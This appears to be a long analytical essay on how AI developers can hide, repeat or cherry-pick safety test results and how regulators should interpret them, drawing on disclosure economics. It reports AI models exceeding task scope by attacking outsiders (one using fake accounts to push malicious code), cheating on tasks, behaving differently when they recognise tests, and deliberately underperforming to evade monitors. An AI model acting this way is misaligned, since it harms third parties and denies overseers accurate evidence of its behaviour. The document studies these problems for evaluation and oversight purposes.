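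In a narrow assessment at Anthropic in March 2026, one staff member of METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). Most outside tests have instead put questions and tasks to a version of the model through an external interface. Those tests can cover many hazards, but not the company's own systems. METR (2026) notes in its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that developers need to make sure their models aren't just getting better at evading monitoring, and calls this "impossible to validate" in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation. An assessment like the one at Anthropic, however, reveals next to nothing about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

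The regulator can learn something from which hazard the developer chooses to test. Suppose the developer shares the regulator's 22.5% estimate for biological weapons and is more confident only about cyberattacks. After a perfect cyber test, it expects the regulator's estimate to average 24.4%. Adding a perfect biological test would leave that average unchanged, so a developer that cares about the average has no reason to pay for one. If it were more worried about biological weapons than the regulator, it would expect the second test to make the average worse. A regulator that receives a thorough report on one hazard and nothing on another therefore has some reason to become more worried about the second. It shouldn't become too much more worried, since a narrow scope can have an innocent explanation. Charnock and colleagues attribute the limits of the Anthropic assessment to its being a first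 pilot.

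## What happens when the developer can hide tests or results?

When developers can hide results, the regulator sees only what they report and has to guess what other results exist. Developers with dangerous models gain from this and those with safe models lose, unless the regulator is too trusting, in which case they all gain.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

A skeptical regulator can force disclosure by assuming the worst of any developer that stays silent, but that assumption is unreasonable if the developer may have nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. As Kartik and colleagues explain, the unraveling toward full disclosure stops in Dye's model because some people have no information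 and cannot prove that they have none.

In the running example, suppose the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer has privately run the test that is right 90% of the time. The developer publishes a pass and hides an alarm. Of the regulator's 1,000 imagined models, 500 are untested, and 200 of those are dangerous. Of the 500 tested models, 290 pass, and their developers say so. The other 210 raise an alarm, and 180 of those are dangerous. The regulator therefore hears nothing about 710 models, of which 380 are dangerous, so its estimate after silence is 53.5%. If p is the chance that the developer has run the test, the general formula is

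estimate after silence = [(1 − p) × 40% + p × 42% × 85.7%] / [(1 − p) + p × 42%]

where 42% is the regulator's chance of an alarm and 85.7% is its estimate after one. A developer with an alarm does much better by hiding it. A developer that never ran the test does worse than the 40% it started with, although it has hidden nothing.

When a developer stays silent, the estimate is 42% if one developer in ten tests privately and 76% if nine in ten do. Kartik and colleagues prove that when results are graded, a developer that is more likely to have a result discloses more of its results, because its silence looks worse.

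The chance that testing produces no result also affects which test the developer picks. Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, finds that if testing often fails to produce usable evidence, someone who can hide results will choose a pass/fail test. As testing becomes more reliable, the pass mark rises or falls depending on whether the choice of test is public.

### One pass out of five

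A developer can also run a test several times and report the best result. Suppose it runs the 90% test five times in private and reports only one pass. Suppose also that the runs are independent given the true state, so a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each run, whatever the other results.

A dangerous model fails all five runs with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it produces at least one pass 41% of the time. A safe model almost always does. A regulator that takes the report at face value lowers its estimate from 40% to 6.9%, as it would after a single honest test. One that knows about the five runs works out

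P(dangerous | at least one pass) = (0.40 × 0.41) / (0.40 × 0.41 + 0.60 × 1.00) ≈ 21%

With the earlier release threshold of 20%, the first regulator would permit release and the second would not.

The missing results matter a great deal. When a dangerous model passes at least one of five runs, there is an 80% chance that the other four all raised alarms. A regulator that saw one pass and four alarms would put the probability that the model is dangerous at 99.8%.

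Suppose a developer holds a risk estimate of 5% and the regulator knows the number of runs. The last column below gives the average estimate that the developer expects the regulator to reach. If the developer reports no pass, the regulator concludes that every run raised an alarm.

| Private runs | Dangerous models with at least one pass | Regulator after a reported pass | Average estimate the developer expects of the regulator |
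| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 19% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 27% | 15.3% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 21.4% | 23.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 30.3% | 31.5% |
| 20 | 88% | 36.9% | 37.3% |

After 20 private runs, a reported pass provides almost no evidence because almost any model could produce one. A confident developer would do far better to publish all its results. With five published runs, it would expect the regulator's estimate to average 6.1%, compared with 23.8% if it reported only a pass. The validation theorem guarantees that full publication is better for this developer, because anyone who has all five results can tell whether at least one was a pass.

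With a credulous regulator, the developer has the opposite incentive. Suppose the regulator takes any reported pass at face value and keeps its estimate at 40% if it hears nothing. Then even a developer that is certain its model is dangerous expects five private runs to lower the regulator's estimate to 26.4% on average. Since every developer gains by testing, willingness to take a free test no longer shows that a developer is less worried than the regulator.

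Assuming that runs are independent makes cheating look easier, because repeating a test that always gives the same result creates no new chances to pass. But a developer can change the prompts, the tools the model may use or the version of the model, and each change may create another chance.

### Why honest developers pay too

Suppose half of all developers run the test once and report the result, while the other half run it five times and report only a pass. If the regulator can't tell them apart, it should put the danger at 15.2% when a developer reports a pass. If it knew the pass came from an honest developer's single test, it should put the danger at 6.9%. Selective reporting by other developers therefore raises the regulator's estimate for an honest developer by more than 8 percentage points.

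Safe models get higher risk estimates when developers test in private, even if all developers behave the same way. If every developer runs five private tests and the regulator knows it, the regulator's risk estimate averages 21% for safe models and 68% for dangerous ones. If each developer ran one open test instead, the averages would be 15% and 78%.

An honest developer can't easily prove that it ran only one test. It can run more tests in front of witnesses, but that takes time and money. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) describes a similar burden on research sponsors. If a sponsor can hide how many experiments it ran, the public takes a short list of results as a sign that bad ones are missing. The sponsor may then do more research than it would if the public could see every experiment.

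The cost of testing can also help honest developers. Herresthal (2022) notes in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) studied persuasion when hidden testing is costly and the tester can choose which individual results to show. In the running example, a dangerous model needs ten runs on average for each pass, and a safe one needs 1.1. Suppose each run costs the developer as much as it would gain from 2 points of the regulator's estimate, and the regulator asks for three passes. The runs would cost about 7 points on average for a safe model and 60 for a dangerous one. The developer of a dangerous model could gain at most 40 points, so it wouldn't try if it knew the model was dangerous. But rerunning an automated test probably costs very little compared with the value of a release, so the regulator would have to ask for many more passes.

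### Can secrecy help the regulator?

Herresthal shows that a regulator can be better off when the company tests in secret, if the company would itself withdraw a product it knew to be unsafe. In her model, the company tolerates more risk than the regulator does. The product stays on the market unless the regulator withdraws it, much as American developers need no federal permit to release an AI model.

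The mechanism is easiest to see with a single test that has three possible results. (The numbers are an illustration and not Herresthal's.)

| Result | Share of dangerous models | Share of safe models | Regulator's estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 10% | 80% | 7.7% |
| Worrying | 40% | 19% | 58.4% |
| Damning | 50% | 1% | 97.1% |

The regulator initially estimates the risk at 40% and withdraws a model if its estimate exceeds 50%. The developer would withdraw the model only above 90%. If the result is going to be public, the developer won't run the test, and the model stays on the market untested. The developer would want to know if the risk were above 90%, but the test is more likely to put it between 50% and 90%, and the regulator would then withdraw a model that the developer still wants to keep on the market.

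If the developer can test in private, it runs the test, withdraws the model if the result is damning, and otherwise says nothing. The regulator can infer that a model still on sale did not get a damning result, so it lowers its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous to 25% and does not intervene. The share of all models that are both dangerous and on the market falls from 40% to 20%, and both the developer and the regulator prefer this outcome.

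Now suppose the developer would withdraw the model above 60%. It would run the test even in public, because a worrying result would concern it almost as much as the regulator. The regulator would see everything, and only 4% of all models would be both dangerous and on the market. With secret testing, the figure would again be 20%. Herresthal proves more generally that if a regulator is initially inclined to leave the product on sale, secrecy makes the regulator worse off when the two sides' standards are close and can make it better off when they are far apart.

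In the second situation, she finds that the regulator can do better still if it has some chance of discovering the hidden results. That chance has to be low enough that the company still tests, and it has to be lower the further apart the two standards are. None of this works if the company wants to sell the product however dangerous it is, because it would never act on a damning result. An AI developer presumably has some reason to withdraw a model it knows to be dangerous, if only to avoid being sued, but the regulator has to judge how strong that reason is.

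### What if someone else is testing too?

A second tester makes hiding a bad result less useful. In the earlier example, the regulator thinks there is an even chance that the developer has privately run the 90% test. Hiding an alarm leaves the regulator's estimate at 53.5% instead of 85.7%, so the developer gains 32 points. If a government institute then runs its own 90% test and publishes the result, a developer that hides an alarm expects the regulator's estimate to average 74.1%, which reduces the gain to 12 points. A penalty equivalent to 20 points would therefore deter the developer from hiding the alarm if the institute tests, but not otherwise.

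Kartik and colleagues prove that when hiding information is costly, senders disclose more if the decision maker has better information from elsewhere. One such cost is a penalty, and the paper gives the example of Honda, which the American road safety regulator fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

The second tester can also discourage the developer from running its own tests. Without an institute, a developer that hasn't yet tested and shares the regulator's 40% estimate can expect a private test to lower the regulator's estimate by an average of 27 points, because it can publish a pass and hide an alarm. If the institute is going to test anyway, the expected reduction from a private test is less than 10 points, because the institute's test already protects an untested developer from some of the suspicion that publishing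 nothing would cause. If a private test cost as much as a 15-point reduction is worth to the developer, it would run the test only when the institute didn't run one.

Kartik and colleagues used the validation theorem to study this choice in an earlier paper, *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts* (2017). They found that experts who can hide what they learn gather less information when others are also gathering it, and that a decision maker may prefer to consult just one expert. A government testing program could likewise replace some of the developers' own testing. This is an improvement if the institute's tests are better, but a developer has access to parts of the model that an institute may lack.

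### Shopping among evaluators

A developer that can't rerun a test may still be able to take its model to several evaluators and publish only the most favorable report. If five evaluators each run a 90% test and their errors are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for five private runs. The published report will be too favorable on average, even if every evaluator is honest and competent.

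*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models selective disclosure of credit ratings. An issuer of a security sees several ratings before selling it and discloses the best one. For simple securities, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by choosing among their ratings. For complex ones, the ratings differ more, and the published ratings become inflated even though each agency's own estimate is unbiased. More competition among agencies makes the problem worse by giving the issuer more ratings to choose from.

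If evaluators' estimates of a model's risk have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the lowest of five estimates will be too low by 1.2 points on average. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the lowest of five will be too low by 5.8 points on average, and the lowest of ten by 7.7. Frontier AI is closer to the complex securities, since the field has no settled way to measure most of the dangers. Lizzeri's finding that competition between certifiers can lead to full revelation offers little reassurance here. In his model, competition improves what certifiers choose to reveal, but it doesn't stop a developer from withholding their reports.

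### When the best result is more informative than a random one

If the regulator knows how many results the developer chose from, it can learn more from the best one than from one picked at random, as Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen proved in *Strategic Sample Selection* (2021).

Suppose each run of a test measures a model's safety with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If the developer reports only the best of five runs, the score will be 11.6 points too high on average, but a regulator that knows there were five can subtract 11.6. The error in the corrected score has a standard deviation of only 6.7, because the highest of five draws varies less than a single draw. The best of five is therefore about as informative as two runs reported honestly, though much less informative than all five.

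The regulator learns more from the best of five runs than from a random run if very large errors in the model's favor are rare enough, as they are under a normal distribution. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, where very large errors are more common, the best of five has a standard deviation of 12.1 and the regulator learns less from it than from a random run. Benchmarks that a model can pass by a lucky guess, or because the answers were in its training data, may have errors more like the exponential case.

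A little selection can also make a pass/fail test more informative. In the running example, the regulator's average squared error falls from 0.089 with one run to 0.073 with the better of two, because a safe model hardly ever fails twice, but rises to 0.129 with the best of five. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that if a test has a fixed number of possible results, the selected report eventually becomes worthless as the number of hidden results grows.

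These benefits all depend on knowing the number of runs. A regulator that subtracts 11.6 will underrate an honest developer that ran the test once, and a regulator that subtracts nothing will be misled if the developer ran it five times.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

The best-documented case of private repeated testing in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that measures models' popularity, not their safety. Users type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores used to rank the models, and developers advertise high rankings.

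In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the score they preferred. In 5,800 comparisons collected from the site between January and March 2025, they identified 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta, all of Meta's shortly before it released Llama 4. Including a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, Meta's total was 43. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

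In a small experiment, they also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. They then submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between.

LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. It added that any provider can submit as many private versions as it likes, capacity permitting. The point about noise is correct, but a company exploits that noise when it publishes only its best score. The intervals were about 20 points either way. If they are standard 95% intervals and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score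 roughly 20 points too high on average, which is more than the difference between the identical copies that had four models ranked between them.

It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but they report about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned critique, objects that the simulation draws scores from a bell curve whose width determines the answer, and estimates the true effect at a tenth of the claimed size or less. Several members of the research team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena had its own reputation to defend. No one disputes that private testing took place, though, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't rely on the simulation.

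Some of the gain from testing many versions is real. If a company tests two different versions and releases the better one, its customers get a better model, and only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading. But this holds only if the company releases the version it tested. Under its April 2026 policy, the leaderboard, now called Arena, requires providers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one they intend to release. It removes a model from the ranking if the two differ. This prevents a company from swapping models after the test, but it doesn't correct for the number of versions tried.

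### How well do people allow for what they aren't shown?

People make some allowance for missing evidence, but usually not enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports the laboratory experiments mentioned earlier, in which the audience thought too well of people who stayed silent. The players who could stay silent also predicted how the audience would react, and they were right on average. Those who expected a gentler reaction withheld more.

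The audience made this mistake when it did not get repeated feedback on outcomes. Regulators of frontier AI seldom get such feedback, because there are few releases and a regulator may never learn what a silent developer was hiding.

Farina and colleagues compared silence with selective reporting in an experiment with 414 students in New York. An urn was either red or yellow, with equal probability. Each ball carried a letter from A to D, and 45% of the balls in a red urn were As, compared with 10% in a yellow one. A sender saw the color of the urn and a number of balls drawn from it, and could show some of them to a receiver, who then estimated the chance that the urn was red. The higher the estimate, the more the sender earned. The experiment varied how many balls the sender could show (one or three) and how many the sender had to choose from (that same number, 10 or 50).

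When senders had no spare balls, they showed only about two thirds of the balls they could. Receivers who saw nothing overestimated the chance of red by 10 points in the one-ball game and by 15 in the three-ball game. When they saw everything the sender had, they overestimated it by 5 points in the one-ball game and underestimated it by 3 in the three-ball game.

With 10 or 50 balls to choose from, senders hardly ever stayed silent, because they could nearly always find something good to show. Receivers knew how many balls had been drawn and became more skeptical when there were more. When shown a single A, they put the chance of red at 82% if it was the only ball drawn, which is correct, and at 64% if the sender had picked it out of 50. But if every sender had shown the best ball, the right answer for 50 draws would have been about 50%, because a yellow urn produces at least one A in 50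 draws 99.5% of the time. A dangerous model that takes the 90% test 50 times has the same 99.5% chance of passing at least once.

Some senders declined to mislead. In the game where senders chose three of 50 balls to show, 17% showed good balls when the urn was red but avoided doing so when it was yellow. Their reports were much more informative than those of the other senders, but they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who always showed their best balls. Even after allowing for such senders, receivers in the games with 50 balls were 10 to 12 points too optimistic on average.

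Farina and colleagues also considered a rule that would force senders to show as many balls as the game allowed. When senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, the rule would have changed almost nothing, because they were already showing at least 95% of the number allowed. Similarly, a rule requiring an AI developer to publish one outside test result would have little effect if the developer had several to choose from.

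## What if developer and regulator disagree about what a test shows?

Publishing every result won't lead the developer and regulator to agree if they interpret the results differently. The validation theorem assumes that both accept the same error rates and, with three or more states, that higher results always indicate worse states. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI, mainly because a dangerous model might recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

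### When a clean result is bad news

Example B.1 in *Online Appendix to Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) describes a test whose alarm sounds only in the middle of three states. In a version for AI, a model can be harmless (harm 0), visibly dangerous (harm 1), or dangerous without showing it when tested (harm 2). The alarm always sounds for the visibly dangerous model and never for the other two.

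| | Harmless | Visibly dangerous | Quietly dangerous | Mean harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer, before the test | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.12 |
| Regulator, before the test | 20% | 50% | 30% | 1.1 |
| Developer, after a clean result | 97.8% | 0% | 2.2% | 0.04 |
| Regulator, after a clean result | 40% | 0% | 60% | 1.2 |

After an alarm, both sides know that the harm is 1. The developer thinks a clean result has a 92% chance, so it expects the regulator's mean after the test to be 0.92 × 1.2 + 0.08 × 1 ≈ 1.18. Although the developer is much less worried than the regulator, it should expect the test to make the regulator more worried. The priors don't cause this, since they are likelihood-ratio ordered.

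A clean result lowers the regulator's probability of any danger from 80% to 60%, which would reassure a regulator that thought the milder and the worse danger equally bad. But the result rules out only the milder danger, and the probability of the worse one doubles from 30% to 60%.

In the two-state example, no result could move the two sides' estimates in opposite directions as long as both accepted the same error rates. Here a clean result lowers the developer's mean and raises the regulator's, and an alarm does the reverse, though neither side has made a mistake.

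The test doesn't need to be much better for the usual direction to return. Suppose it also catches some of the quiet models:

| Share of quietly dangerous models that set off the alarm | Regulator after a clean result | Regulator after an alarm | Average the developer expects of the regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 10% | 1.15 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| 18.5% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
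| 50% | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.38 | 0.14 |

With these beliefs, a test that catches more than about one in five quiet models moves the regulator's estimate towards the developer's on average, even though the test's results are still not well ordered.

The same kind of test can also encourage exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues study a sender that can spend money to look better than it is. In an example with the badly ordered test, the gain from looking slightly better is up to twice what it would be with no test. Better outside information normally makes such spending less worthwhile, because it tends to undo the false impression.

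### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

A model can be quiet in this sense if it recognizes a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers have good evidence that models can recognize tests, which they call evaluation awareness, but patchier evidence on how much this changes the models' behavior.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use, drawn from a collection of 746. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. An earlier benchmark by Needham and colleagues (2025) found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, but the two studies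 used different records and questions, so their scores don't show a trend.

Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answer honestly, which nobody has verified. The records of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

Researchers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Li and colleagues report that in 2025 the evaluation group Apollo Research saw Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some runs, and that Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 climb from 20% to 80% during training. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that OpenAI's GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is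 learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models started near zero and came close to the American ones within a few months.

The rate at which models write that they are being tested doesn't always rise. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found such statements in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But a model can recognize a test without writing that down, so a lower rate could mean that the model recognizes tests less often or just that it mentions them less often.

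Anthropic has tried to get around this problem by examining a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that the company scores each transcript from its automated audits on whether the model treats the situation as a test and lets that affect a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 did both in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

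A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

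Other evidence suggests smaller effects. Across all its GPT-5 tests, Apollo found less deception where there was more awareness, but this pattern came from differences between test environments. Apollo found no consistent link within a single environment, and withdrew its earlier interpretation that awareness made GPT-5 behave better. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce found that models become more cautious when they believe they are talking to an AI company's staff, but the effects were small on average (described in Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*).

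### What does a score of zero mean?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disagreed with a developer about what a test showed while investigating an accident of its own. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

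AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a hacking task to finish and a chance to attack an outsider. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and the main reason given in their reasoning when they did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
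| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

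The two zeros at the bottom mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it found no workable way to attack, so its zero offers little reassurance if the next model is more skilled. Opus 5.5 mostly gave the right reasons for holding back, but it may also have detected that it was in a test.

Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when AISI asked afterwards, it identified the run as an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Claude models, which attacked rarely or never, mentioned the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether those models are better behaved or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) says Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, although they shared findings and both had access to unredacted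 transcripts.

A model's statements about an action can also be a poor guide to whether it will take that action. AISI replayed the July incident in simulation, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though when asked directly it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Most of the other models tested showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. A developer could cite a model's answers while a regulator cites its actions, and both would be describing the model accurately.

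### When each side discounts the result it dislikes

Doubts like these are disagreements about the test's error rates. In the running example, where the developer's prior is 5% and the regulator's is 40%, suppose the regulator thinks that half of all dangerous models would recognize the 90% test and then behave exactly like safe ones. It then believes the test catches only 50% of dangerous models. A pass lowers its estimate to 27.0% instead of 6.9%, and an alarm raises it to 76.9%. A developer that still believes the 90% figure, but knows that the regulator doesn't, should expect the regulator's estimate after the test to average 34.0%, compared with 17.9% if both believed it.

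The developer can discount alarms in a similar way. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated. It may have attacked because it treated the exercise as a game with no victims, in which case the 32% overstates how often it would attack real targets. Suppose the developer therefore thinks safe models set off the alarm 60% of the time.

| | Developer | Regulator | Gap |
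| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 5% | 40% | 35 points |
| After a pass | 1.3% | 27.0% | 25.7 points |
| After an alarm | 7.3% | 76.9% | 69.6 points |

Both sides now expect the test to widen the gap between their estimates. The developer expects an average gap of 53 points, and the regulator expects 37. The developer also expects the regulator's estimate to rise to 58% on average, because it expects many alarms that it will consider false but the regulator won't. A developer in this position should decline the test even if it sincerely believes its own 5% estimate.

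The regulator has better grounds for doubting passes than the developer has for discounting failures. In the July incident, Mythos 5 also stated that its targets were simulated, but they were real. AISI concluded that a model's belief that it is in a simulation is weak evidence that it is, and advised evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence even when the model expresses that belief. That seems right, although a regulator shouldn't read 32% as a forecast of how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which supports the regulator's doubts about passes.

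OpenAI's own results for Astra are open to the same doubts. On a test that the company built after an earlier hacking incident, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI presents this as one sign that Astra is its most aligned model. Apollo, which had early access, found that Astra wrote about being tested much more than Sol did. According to the AI news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". Apollo thus thinks a clean result should barely change the estimated odds that the model is dangerous. A week after the release, OpenAI added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

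### Disagreement that no amount of testing can settle

Under the merging theorem, more tests would normally reduce a disagreement. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this can fail when people are unsure how to interpret the evidence. Even a very long record then reveals only how often each signal appears, and more than one combination of true state and signal accuracy may explain that frequency. People therefore rely on their original opinions about which combination is more plausible.

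In the running example, suppose thousands of runs settle at one alarm in ten. A safe model would produce that rate, but so would a dangerous model that recognized the test. The regulator began with 60% on safe and 20% on dangerous and able to recognize the test, so its estimate of danger settles at 25%. If the developer thinks a dangerous model has only a 1% chance of recognizing the test, its estimate settles at 0.05%. Further runs can't change either estimate, because both explanations predict the same results. The regulator's estimate would stay above the earlier release threshold of 20%, so the developer could never get permission by paying for more tests.

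This doesn't contradict the merging theorem, because the two sides agree that the next run has a one-in-ten chance of an alarm. They disagree about what the model will do outside the test, which the test doesn't measure.

The regulator in this example has a large doubt, but Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz prove that even a vanishingly small one can leave a substantial disagreement. Whether it does depends on how much probability people give to signals being far more or less accurate than they expect. Small doubts cause little lasting disagreement if that probability falls quickly, as in a bell curve, but can cause a lot if it falls slowly. Evaluators themselves say that models' awareness of being tested makes their results harder to interpret, so it is hard to argue that a regulator should treat a badly misleading test as extremely unlikely.

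### Rare failures

Some failures are simply too rare for a test to find, even if the model makes no attempt to look good. Suppose a model fails in a share p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of n clean runs in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million clean runs.

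AISI ran Opus 5.5 300 times and saw no attempted deliveries, which gives an upper bound of 1%. But these were 100 scenarios run three times each. If repeats of a scenario always turn out the same way, there are only 100 independent trials and the bound is 3%. Either bound applies to real use only if the model behaves there as it does in AISI's scenarios.

Serious failures can be this rare in practice. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents, spanning six runs, in which Claude had got into outside organizations' systems (TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026)). That is one run in 23,500. If such runs occurred independently at that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 4% chance of including at least one. Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident came to light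 later. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an opportunity to fail. All four incidents occurred in one outside partner's tests, where a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet. In AISI's July exercise, which gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, the model overstepped in about one in five runs. A developer could therefore correctly quote a rate of one in 23,500, and a regulator one in five.

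The two sides can also read a clean record differently because they disagree about how rarely a dangerous model would fail. Suppose a safe model never fails, the developer thinks a dangerous one would fail once in 100 runs, and the regulator thinks it would fail once in 10,000. After 300 clean runs, the developer's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous drops from 5% to 0.3%, while the regulator's drops from 40% to 39.3%.

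### Can capability tests settle the matter?

A developer can reply that the model's behavior under test doesn't matter if the model can't do the harm. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* distinguishes capability tests, which examine what a model can do, from alignment tests, which must determine whether it will misbehave when it has the chance. A capability test avoids the problem of rare failures, because a model that can't break into a well-defended network won't do so even once in a million uses.

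Anthropic tested a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5, one that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and found it well below the level needed to run a political or commercial influence campaign on its own. The company could therefore discount that danger without relying on the finished model's good behavior.

Adding a capability test can also fix the problem with the badly ordered test in Example B.1. Suppose the worst harm requires an ability that all quietly dangerous models and half of harmless models have, and a second test detects that ability perfectly. If the first test is clean and the model lacks the ability, the regulator's mean falls to zero. The developer expects the first test alone to raise the regulator's mean from 1.1 to 1.18, but expects the two tests together to lower it to 0.79. This benefit shrinks as models improve and more harmless models gain the ability. Once more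 than about 88% of them have it, the developer should again expect testing to make the regulator more worried.

For cyberattacks, the best current models are past that point. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The change was quick. In AISI's scenarios, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, and its outputs mainly gave practical obstacles as the reason. Its more capable successors, Sol and Astra, tried in 7% and 32% of runs. AISI thinks growing ability may partly explain the rise.

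For influence campaigns, test results became unclear within a few model releases. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

The reply still holds where a model falls far short of the ability a harm requires, provided that the model was trying. A low score might mean that it held back, whereas a high score is convincing because a model can't easily fake a skill. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. Astra did this when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, so the finding shows that it can hide an ability, not that it tends to. Even so, a regulator who doubts Astra's good behavior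 has some reason to doubt its low scores too.

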